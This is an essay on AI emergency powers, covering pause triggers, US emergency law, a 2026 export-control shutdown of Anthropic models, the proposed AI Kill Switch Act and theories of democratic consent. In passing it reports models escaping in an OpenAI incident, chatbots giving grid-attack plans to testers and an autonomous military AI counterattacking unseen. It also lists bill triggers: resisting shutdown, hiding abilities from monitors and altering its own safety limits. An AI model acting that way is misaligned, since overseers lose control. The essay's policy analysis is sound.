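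A vague trigger covers cases its drafters didn't foresee, but people who dislike the consequence will dispute whether it applies. One solution is to let a single party decide. Under the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal, a participant only had to believe that another was seriously breaking the deal, so Russia could contest the complaint but couldn't block it. In 2020 the dispute was over the word "participant", which had seemed precise when diplomats wrote the clause. Giving one party this much power is also dangerous if it acts in bad faith, and few governments would accept an AI pause that any rival could start.

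Having an expert panel decide when to act is a compromise between a trigger based on a fixed number and one based on a single party's belief, but the panel must decide how sure it needs to be before acting. Suppose that missing the start of an intelligence explosion would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. To minimize expected harm, the panel should act whenever the probability of an explosion is above one in 21, or about 5%. But about 19 in 20 alarms raised just above that level would be false, and Congress would probably cancel the procedure after a few needless pauses.

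False alarms are easier to tolerate when the first consequences are mild. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of its protections. A law could go further and use two triggers. The first would be precise and set low, for example at a 1.4-fold rise in the pace of progress on a published index. It would only require the company to show its full data to the panel and the committee to meet within 48 hours. The second would rest on the panel's judgement and could lead to a pause. If developers found a way to stay below the index threshold, a majority of the panel could start the first stage anyway. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic before they published their assessment. Panel members who had been reading the company's data since the first trigger could probably decide much faster whether the second had been met.

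## Emergency powers delegated to officials

A panel's finding cannot stop anything unless someone has the legal power to act on it. When a legislature delegates emergency powers to officials, the most important terms of the law are who may declare an emergency, what they may then do, how long the emergency lasts and who can end it.

### How American emergency law works

The *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (Cato Institute, 2022) reports that nine in ten countries have constitutions that provide for emergencies and specify who can declare one. The American Constitution is an exception, so presidents mostly rely on powers that Congress has granted by statute.

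The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out the common procedure. The president signs a declaration, names the statutes to be used and informs Congress. The act doesn't define an emergency, and nobody else has to agree that there is one. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has counted over 130 powers that a declaration can make available. Healy points out in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* that most require little more than the president's signature.

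A declaration lapses after a year, but the president can renew it any number of times by publishing a notice. Congress can also end it early. Michael Waldman of the Brennan Center notes that the original act let a majority in Congress do so without the president's signature, but that this provision turned out to be unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president with 34 loyal senators can keep an emergency in place.

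Congress had time to consider the funding President Trump wanted for the Mexican border wall, and repeatedly refused it. In 2019, Trump declared an emergency to get the money another way. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) contrasts this with earlier declarations outside the field of economic sanctions, which had followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Unlawful border crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." The Senate voted 59 to 41 to end the emergency and the House agreed, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House couldn't override the veto.

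Congress has occasionally prevailed over a president on emergency powers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition. Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, when few people still wanted the emergency to continue.

The emergency law presidents use most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and it lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It is the basis of most American sanctions. A president could use it fairly easily to keep a foreign developer's model out of the country. The act would be poorly suited to the grid fault if an American company were selling the model to American hospitals.

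Judges seldom question whether an emergency exists, but they have recently become stricter about what a president may do in one. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under an emergency law. In 2025, as the magazine Reason reported, the US Court of International Trade ruled that IEEPA did not allow Trump to impose tariffs on nearly all imports. The Supreme Court agreed in February 2026, by six votes to three, after importers had been paying the tariffs for more than ten months. If an emergency order cut off a service that a hospital needed for that long, the government couldn't make up for the loss afterwards as it can by refunding a tariff.

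### A declaration without legal force

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The Senate held no vote afterwards.

Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law, which it can do without an emergency. He and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI, permanently ban superintelligence, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill has not advanced since it went to a Senate committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will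 control both chambers.

Even a presidential declaration would not have paused AI by itself. The president would have had to find authority for the pause in one of the 130 or so emergency statutes, and after the tariff and student debt rulings, a court might well have refused to read one that broadly.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The American government has already taken leading AI models offline without declaring an emergency. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department told the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

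The department used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls it the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to the most advanced AI models. For years before that, such controls had mostly covered chips and computing equipment. On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic cooperated and never challenged the order in court, so no judge has ruled on whether the law allows such a use.

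It took hours to switch the models off and 18 days to restore them. The order's stated aim was to protect national security, but CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that it hurt the people who defend computer systems against attack. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the danger justified the shutdown.

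Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the broader complaint that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent standard for when to use it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies and a trusted process for evaluating the risks. One proportionate remedy would have been to let Anthropic keep serving vetted hospitals and grid operators while officials investigated. The government adopted something similar after two weeks.

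Officials acted quickly under an old law in the June shutdown, which weakens the common argument that they would be helpless without new emergency powers. A new law could still be valuable if it set conditions that the old one lacks.

### The shutdown powers on offer

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models had escaped, according to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the outgoing Congress ends.

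The bill has two main parts. The first requires large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model running, cut off particular users or shut the model down entirely. The second lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order has to be proportionate. It can follow any of four kinds of "covered incident":

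- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The sponsors' summary, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower. It requires the Secretary to find that an incident "has occurred", and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The power-grid fault would therefore not qualify, because government testers discovered it and nobody has been hurt yet. A recent federal test resembled this example.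 Kornbluh reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, posing as attackers, got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for attacking the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. The result would probably not have allowed the Secretary to order anything.

The trigger is very broad in other ways. The last two kinds of incident don't require any harm, and the bill's examples of an unintended goal include a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission. A coding assistant that loosened a file permission to finish a job might qualify. A proportionate response to that would be mild, but the Secretary makes the initial decision about what is proportionate.

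The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, it leaves out a model that a developer keeps for its own research, the kind most likely to drive an intelligence explosion. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could close the gap, though a year is a long time during an intelligence explosion.

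A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, so an official loses nothing by staying silent. The default rules for hazardous waste had the opposite effect, because they gave industry a reason to want the agency to finish. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline, so an 18-day shutdown could be over before it rules. The order has no end date, and although the Secretary must report it to Congress, Congress doesn't have to vote on it.

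Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or up to $360 million for a shutdown as long as the one in June. A company that earned $40 billion a year from its models would take in about $110 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

Speed also depends on how soon officials learn of an incident, since the power to shut down a model within hours is of little use if they learn of it two weeks late. Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report an incident. California's existing law also allows 15 days in ordinary cases but only 24 hours when there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

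California may soon go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and in November the state published its recommendations. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state safety standards, independent testing, and verified shutdown protocols. The state would also have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop its own successors. Four outside experts advised on the report, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, so a state order could reach many of the same developers as a federal one.

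Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. One non-profit urged Newsom to call a special session or act under existing powers. A separate proposed ballot measure would create a state commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office.

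In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and give it a targeted power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a trade blog, notes that both this phrase and California's "emergency" require judgement, and that the summaries don't specify what evidence would be enough. Unlike the Kill Switch Act's trigger, "serious and immediate danger" could cover the grid fault before anyone exploited it.

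| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (in force) | A declaration, with no definition of an emergency | President | One year, renewable by the president without limit | Congress can end it, subject to veto |
| Export control order of June 2026 | National security concerns in an unpublished order | Commerce Department | Until the department lifted it, after 18 days | No court challenge |
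| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit | Same Secretary within days, then a federal appeals court |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal regulator | Not specified in summary | Not specified in summary |
| California recommendations (summary) | "An emergency" | State government | Not specified in summary | Not specified in summary |

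Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies do, according to Transformer. A slow regulator would then delay a dangerous model rather than let it through. This would make some emergency orders unnecessary, but it wouldn't help with a fault that testers discovered after the release.

### The case for using them

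In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Berkeley law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend a wide use of emergency powers, though not specifically for AI. They argue that legislative gridlock has left governments poorly equipped for economic, health and energy crises. Leaders have already used emergency powers to respond to such crises, sometimes to bring about lasting change. Under the older legal doctrine, these powers exist to restore life as it was before the emergency, and the doctrine offers no good way to judge a measure with a different purpose.

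One proposal would have courts apply two new tests to emergency measures. A measure must have broad agreement across parties and institutions, and it must not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. It must also have a time limit. Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt would fail these tests, while President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry would pass. Congress hadn't approved that rescue, but Bush, President-elect Obama and the leaders of both parties supported it.

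The tests would suit the grid order fairly well. A minister could call the other party leaders that evening to ask for their support, which would take an hour instead of months. Under the second test, a judge would have reason to ask what happens to hospital patients when the model goes offline, and a minister who expected that question would be more likely to include the hospital clause.

Schmidt and Kimbrell object to the whole approach in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. According to Chachko and Linos, they find the consensus test arbitrary and amorphous. American surveillance after 2001 suggests a more specific problem. The PATRIOT Act passed the Senate 98 to 1, so it would easily have met the consensus test. Chachko and Linos accept that fear can produce agreement, and rely on a time limit and the other test, which protects vulnerable groups, to catch mistakes. But the bulk collection of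 phone records affected nearly everyone, so that test might have missed it. Congress had also set an end date for the section of the law behind the programme, but renewed the section more than once. Agreement among party leaders is better than one official's opinion, but it cannot replace published evidence.

### The case against

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, worries that AI will make emergency powers routine. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), he warns that fear of catastrophe could lead state and federal officials to invoke them before any emergency occurs. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Frazier add that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten American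 adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. With so many worried voters, a politician could gain from declaring an emergency even on thin evidence.

Frazier's objection fits ordinary emergencies better than it fits AI. People can usually see that a hurricane has arrived, and most of the response comes afterwards. For an open-weight model, an order may be effective only before release. The Kill Switch Act addresses Frazier's concern by requiring an incident first, so it doesn't cover the grid fault. A legislature has to risk officials acting either too early or too late. It could limit the harm from acting too early by allowing only mild measures before an incident, such as a short release delay or a restriction to vetted customers, and reserving full shutdowns for afterwards.

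The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would themselves threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 American plan for encryption that the government could unlock, and it failed partly because experts found weaknesses in it. The danger is real when grid operators depend on a model for their own defence, because an attacker who could trigger the shutdown would do so just before striking. However, the comparison is imperfect because the Kill Switch Act leaves the switch with the company, whereas the Clipper plan would have given the government access to the keys. Developers also already need a way to turn off their own services, as Anthropic showed in June. Moving users to a backup system or an earlier model, as the bill suggests, would reduce the harm from any shutdown.

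### How emergency powers have turned out

National emergencies in the United States expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents usually do. About 50 were in force in 2025, and the oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. Most of them support sanctions against particular countries or groups, so American life depends on emergency powers less than the number suggests. But the repeated renewals show that an annual expiry date achieves little when the president alone decides whether to extend an emergency.

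In 2001, for example, Congress let the main export control law lapse, and President Bush declared an emergency over the lapse so that the rules could continue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. Legislators had less reason to write one because the emergency power kept the rules working for those 17 years.

Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Waldman notes that it ignored this duty until recently.

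Other countries have had much worse outcomes with emergency powers. In Venezuela, President Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency in 2016 and renewed it repeatedly. The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* describes how Maduro ruled by decree while the legislature lost its role and the government made dissent a crime.

*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. This is a relative increase. If four in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, the finding implies that seven in 100 would decline under an emergency and the great majority still would not.

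It also can't establish that emergency powers caused the decline. Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and economic collapses, and any of these can damage a democracy even without a decree. Some leaders have already decided to weaken their opponents and declare an emergency as a convenient way to do it. Without emergency powers, Maduro might have used friendly judges instead. Researchers can compare countries that responded differently to similar crises, but leaders still choose when to declare an emergency, and the most ambitious ones are probably the quickest to do so.

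The study is even weaker evidence about AI shutdown orders, because a general state of emergency often lets a government ban protests or detain people without trial, while the power to suspend a software product is much narrower. That power may broaden, though, if most people come to use AI models to follow the news and write to their representatives. An official who can switch off one model and leave its rivals running would then have some control over public debate.

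### Time limits and votes

Reformers mostly want emergency powers to end unless Congress approves them. The Cato Institute proposes that new declarations expire within about 20 days without approval, or 90 days for those under IEEPA, and that Congress vote each year on any renewal. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have allowed 30 days. Schmidt reports in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that the bill passed House and Senate committees in late 2024 with only one vote against it, but nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress.

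At present, an emergency continues if Congress does nothing, but under these proposals it would end. The border wall emergency would have ended within weeks because only 41 senators supported it. But neither limit would have affected the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted 18 days. Orders about AI models can do most of their good or harm within a week, so an AI law would need a much shorter first limit. It might allow an order to stand for three days on the official's authority alone, then require published reasons and an independent review for any extension.

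The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each renewal of emergency powers should be harder than the last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, 60% could extend it for two more, and 70% for another two. After that, each extension would need 80%. South Africa has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%.

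Ackerman was thinking of the powers governments take after a terrorist attack, such as detaining suspects. As the fear behind them fades, a growing minority can stop a government from keeping these powers out of habit. The rule would be harder to apply to AI. If the grid fault still had no fix after seven months, 21 of 100 senators could put the model back online, and a large developer might find that many sympathetic senators. The rising threshold would give Congress a good reason to pass an ordinary law before then, but most laws take much longer than seven months. A sensible compromise would apply Ackerman's rule to broad powers, such as a halt to all advanced AI research, and let a simple majority extend an order against a specific fault for as long as tests could still reproduce the fault.

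### Keeping the declarer apart from the user

In the Roman Republic, a consul named a dictator on the Senate's advice, and the dictator normally held office for no more than six months. This was meant to keep the person who announced the emergency from gaining power from it. American law mostly lacks this separation. The president both declares a national emergency and uses the resulting powers. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide that an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the company's first appeal. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials, but both serve the same president.

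An independent agency might once have been the obvious choice to make the finding. As Kornbluh points out, the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most such agencies at will, so an agency head who refused to find an emergency could be dismissed immediately. A panel of outside experts would be freer to refuse, particularly if its members served fixed terms and published their reasons.

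American banking law offers a model for dividing emergency power among institutions while still acting quickly. Under a 2010 act, the government can take over a failing financial company whose collapse would endanger the economy. For most such companies, two-thirds of the boards of two separate regulators must recommend the takeover, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to decide whether the main findings were arbitrary. If the court misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead. No secretary used the power in the act's first 15 years, so nobody knows how carefully a judge could examine the evidence in a day. The review is still much faster than the one a company would get under the Kill Switch Act.

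State legislatures could also share the work. Frazier, who now warns against early use of emergency powers, notes in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) that 35 state constitutions have Cold War provisions for keeping government running in a disaster. Legislatures have rarely invoked them, and courts have not settled which events trigger them or what they allow. Frazier wants scholars and legislators to work this out before an emergency.

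In the grid fault example, the banking model might let an expert panel confirm the test result in the afternoon and the minister sign the order that evening. The developer would have until the next evening to persuade a judge that the finding was arbitrary. Vetted hospitals and grid operators would keep their access in the meantime, since an attacker is unlikely to be among them. The order would lapse unless the minister published the reasons within three days.

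## When fast action bypasses democratic consent

A minister's emergency order can do something that parliament would have refused to allow, even with a judge's review and a three-day limit. Whether it bypasses parliament depends on what people agreed to beforehand. In a democracy, consent means permission from the people a decision binds, or from representatives they can vote out. An action bypasses that consent if it settles a question that the representatives have neither decided nor knowingly left to whoever is acting, and if they get no real chance to decide it while they can still change the result.

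A legislature can act quickly without being bypassed. Congress passed the CARES Act two weeks after President Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency, and although its members had little time to think, they made the decision themselves. There was no such rush over the border wall, but Trump bypassed Congress by declaring an emergency to get money it had repeatedly refused.

A decision made early can still have democratic consent. In 1984, Congress scheduled the final ban on untreated hazardous waste for 1990, and it could have repealed the ban at any time before then. An early decision bypasses consent if only officials take part in it. For example, a ministry would bypass parliament if it secretly wrote a suspension order and set it to take effect automatically.

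### Why executives act first

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains the classic defence of acting without the legislature. Locke, an English philosopher, held that governments get their authority from consent. But he also thought rulers needed "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without the law's direction and sometimes against it. He reasoned that a legislature isn't always sitting, that it is usually "too numerous, and so too slow", and that nobody can foresee every accident when writing laws. For example, a strict reading of the law may forbid anyone to pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire next door.

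Locke reconciled prerogative with consent by treating prerogative as a power the people permit. They acquiesce in a ruler's actions, and if they come to dispute the power, they ask whether its use has tended to help or harm them. But people can't acquiesce in something they don't know about, and for seven years most Americans didn't know that the government was collecting their phone records in bulk.

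Locke also warned that good rulers are the most dangerous to liberty, because people let them go beyond the law and worse successors then cite the precedent. If a ruler with that freedom also controls when the legislature meets, Locke thought no judge on earth could settle a dispute between the ruler and the legislature. The people could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance.

The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), think modern legislatures have little choice but to hand over power. They compare the American responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Both times, Congress made mostly minor changes to the executive's proposals and gave it broad new authority. Before a crisis, legislators lack information and have little reason to prepare. They can't tell who would gain or lose from an emergency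 law, which should make them impartial but also means no party fights for it. Once the crisis begins, a large body with two chambers and many committees can't manage events from day to day. Posner and Vermeule take the idea that legislatures "come too late" from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist hostile to liberal democracy.

Officials then turn to old laws. In 1933, President Roosevelt regulated the banks under a 1917 statute on trading with the enemy. In 2008, the government rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans, by structuring what was in effect a purchase as a loan.

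This history is persuasive, but Posner and Vermeule analyze institutions as they are and set aside proposals for reform. Pre-agreed procedures are one such reform, so the article doesn't rule them out. It does give a reason to be pessimistic about them. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed several laws to restrain future presidents, including the National Emergencies Act, but soon lost the will to enforce them.

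Posner and Vermeule rely more on political checks than legal ones to restrain the president. They note that President Bush claimed less power in 2008 than in 2001, after losing popularity and credibility. In Harvard Law School's *New book by Vermeule and Posner*, Vermeule predicts a president-centred democracy that stops short of "some sort of Caesarism", or one-man rule. But elections are a slow check on an order that can do most of its harm within a week.

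The political theorist William Scheuerman, in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), makes a similar forecast but regrets it. Liberal thinkers held legislatures in high regard because legislatures debate slowly and include many points of view. Alexander Hamilton, defending the American Constitution in the 1780s, thought quick decisions in a legislature did more harm than good, but wanted an executive capable of "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". If the executive is best equipped to act fast, and social and economic acceleration keeps increasing the demand for fast action, the executive is likely to gain the most power. A legislature that tries to keep up may have to give up the deliberation that justified its authority. A president also has a reason to exaggerate or even invent crises.

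Scheuerman admits that only systematic research could show whether acceleration has strengthened executives. He also questions the assumption that executives act quickly. A modern executive is a collection of competing departments, and even dictatorships can be slow to carry out simple tasks. Meanwhile, citizens can now exchange views instantly, whereas Hamilton's contemporaries waited weeks for letters.

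### Deliberation done beforehand

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard theorist, argues in a Boston Review interview with David Johnson that people don't have to choose between thinking and acting quickly, because they can deliberate about laws and protocols in advance and then act on them without delay. A surgeon can stay calm in an emergency by mentally rehearsing nine of the ten steps beforehand, leaving some attention for the one that has to be invented. Scarry's examples include Switzerland, where voters in 2003 kept a law requiring citizens to build a fallout shelter at home or pay towards a public one.

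Some of the procedures Scarry defends are meant to slow governments down. When people complain that it takes too much effort to persuade Congress and the public to go to war, Scarry answers that this is "precisely what the Constitution intended" (quoted in Anna Hadfield's 2011 review of Scarry's book, both titled *Thinking in an Emergency*).

Preparation can also help with events that nobody rehearsed. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, members of Japan's neighbourhood associations came to help clear the rubble. They had never practised for an earthquake, but Scarry thinks that sweeping their streets, looking after the streetlights, and caring for local children and elderly people had given them the habit of taking responsibility.

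But a neighbour doesn't need anyone's consent to clear rubble from the road. If the volunteers had started demolishing damaged houses, they would have needed authority as well as skill, and years of sweeping streets would not have given them that authority.

### Consent to a situation nobody foresaw

Scarry and Schmitt disagree most sharply about whether consent given in advance can cover an unforeseen event. The argument that it can runs as follows:

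1. People can consent to a rule without knowing every result it will have.
2. Legislators can write a rule that applies to events they haven't imagined.
3. An official who follows the rule in such an event does what the legislators permitted.
4. So the action has their consent.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, because elections depend on it. Voters choose a government without knowing what it will have to decide. The second premise is also true, but the broader the wording, the less the legislators have decided, as the 2008 bank rescue showed. Schmitt's followers expect emergency laws to be too vague for courts to enforce.

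The third premise is the weakest, since an official can obey a law's wording and still do something the legislators never considered. Suppose a town council lets the fire chief demolish any house in the path of a fire. The council doesn't need to know how a fire will start, because it has weighed the loss of one house against the loss of a street. But if one of the houses now contains the pump for the town's drinking water, the rule still allows the chief to demolish it, though the council never considered losing the water.

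Consent given in advance can be greatly weakened if the emergency response does harm that legislators didn't foresee, but it matters little whether they foresaw the emergency's cause. They can validly consent to a response to unknown emergencies if they have considered the worst harm the response could do and set limits to match. This is fairly easy for a 30-day suspension of one AI model, but not for a power to take "all necessary measures".

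This also helps with the one step in ten that Scarry's surgeon has to invent. Officials can improvise the order in which they switch off servers without anyone's consent, but if they improvise which hospitals lose service, they need fresh approval or a way to reverse the decision quickly.

### Five tests

Several questions follow from these arguments:

- Who authorised the action? Preparation counts as consent only if the public or its representatives took part, or knowingly left it to officials.
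- How closely does the case match what they authorised, especially in the harm the action could do?
- Can anyone reverse it? If so, the legislature can still have the last word.
- Who can contest it, and can they do so in time?
- Does the ordinary process resume? Locke defended prerogative as a way to act until the legislature could conveniently meet.

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. Amnesty International's *Thinking in an Emergency*, an excerpt from Scarry's book, describes children in the Indian hill town of Ooty who used to walk to school two by two in a long line. After Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended the right of assembly in June 1975, they had to walk in single file or small groups, and even they could see that something had changed. Scarry points out that most losses of rights leave no visible sign, so people who aren't directly harmed may never notice.

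The ordinary process may not resume if officials have relabelled ordinary policy as an emergency. In 2025, President Trump declared an energy emergency and told agencies to speed up energy permits. In *Normalizing Emergencies*, the legal scholar Brandon Johnson argues that agencies would normally have handled this through existing procedures, and that the emergency label did little except cut short public comment and environmental review.

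An action has representatives' consent if they authorised it and the case closely matches what they authorised. Otherwise, officials can still avoid bypassing representatives by choosing an action they can reverse, letting people contest it and returning the question to the legislature soon.

### Three invented cases

The first case uses a pre-drafted option. Parliament has publicly debated and endorsed a draft order that would suspend any AI model that helps users attack the power grid, but would give hospitals 21 days' grace. A general law lets ministers issue such orders. Two years later, testers find a model that helps users tamper with water treatment. An AI system changes "power grid" to "water supply" in the draft, and the minister signs it. Ambulance dispatchers, who started using the model after the debate, lose access at midnight because the grace period covers only hospitals.

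In another country, a panel finds that AI progress has doubled in speed, which triggers a pre-agreed procedure: a 30-day pause in AI development and an international conference. Any agreement takes effect ten days after signature unless parliament rejects it. The delegates sign a 300-page text that gives an international board control over the country's AI chips for 20 years.

In the third case, the head of an agency has delegated emergency authority to suspend any model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". Eight days before an election, the agency head suspends a popular chatbot for 30 days because it has given some users the wrong polling hours. Rival chatbots, which make similar mistakes, stay online. The evidence is secret, and an appeal takes 60 days.

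| Test | Water order | Chip agreement | Chatbot suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | Parliament, after public debate | Parliament, by approving the procedure | Legislature, in broad terms |
| Match | Close, except for ambulances | Poor, since parliament considered a month's pause | Doubtful, since the harm could include a distorted election |
| Reversible | Service yes, deaths no | Only if other countries agree | Service yes, election no |
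| Who can contest it | Dispatchers, before a judge the next morning | Parliament, within ten days | Developer, after the election |
| Ordinary process | Parliament votes within ten days | Doesn't resume for 20 years | Resumes after the election |

The water order is mostly sound. Parliament weighed the loss of a model against an attack on an essential service, so it matters little that the service turned out to be water. But parliament never considered ambulances, and a patient could die before a judge hears from the dispatchers in the morning. The minister should give the dispatchers the same 21 days as hospitals, because without that change this part of the order bypasses parliament.

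The chip agreement bypasses parliament even though everyone followed the procedure. At two minutes a page, members need ten hours to read the text, which leaves little time to ask anyone else about it. If they run out of time, their silence counts as approval by default. The pause itself is acceptable, because parliament considered it and it ends after 30 days. Reversing the default, so that the agreement lapses unless parliament approves it, would solve most of the problem.

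The chatbot suspension is the worst of the three because nobody can repeat the last week of an election campaign, even though the agency can restore the service in minutes. A better order would require the company to refer questions about voting to the official website, and would let a court hear the company's objections within a day.

### How AI could concentrate power in a presidency

Officials could fail these tests more easily as they use more AI. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture that predates the June 2026 shutdown, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the American presidency.

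A constant threat from attackers with AI could be used to justify permanent emergency powers. A president might order surveillance of all network traffic during an attack on the grid and keep the system running after the danger had passed. AI could also let the government enforce every law against everyone. Legislators often set harsh penalties because they expect officials to pursue only serious cases. If software detected every visa overstay and started a case against each person, far more people would be punished than legislators intended, even though the law had not changed.

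Rozenshtein also expects AI to help a president dominate public debate by sending each citizen different messages. The constitutional right to free speech wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit what the government itself says. In national security, legislators and judges would struggle to check AI decisions that even experts can't explain, particularly when the evidence is secret.

Finally, a president could use AI to control the rest of the executive. An AI model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo and answer for the president on questions the president had never considered. This could remove much of the competition between departments that Scheuerman describes, along with the expert dissent that sometimes stops a bad order.

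One of Rozenshtein's scenarios begins at 3:47 a.m., when a foreign military AI probes the electricity grid's control systems. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack in less than a second, and determines that protocols officials approved earlier authorize it. Within three minutes it has disrupted the other country's air defences and power grids. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day, when the news breaks.

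The scenario poses a problem for Scarry's view, because the system follows a procedure that people prepared in advance. But officials prepared it without Congress. And while rehearsal frees some of a surgeon's attention for an unexpected step, automating every step leaves no one to notice what the officials failed to foresee.

These are forecasts, and courts have already resisted one of the trends behind them. Rozenshtein's examples of emergency power included Trump's tariffs, which the Supreme Court rejected four months after the lecture. Besides time limits on emergencies, Rozenshtein suggests creating an independent inspector general for AI and requiring human approval of critical decisions. But presidents can veto such laws, and the people who approve decisions may start approving them automatically.

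### Dividing security powers

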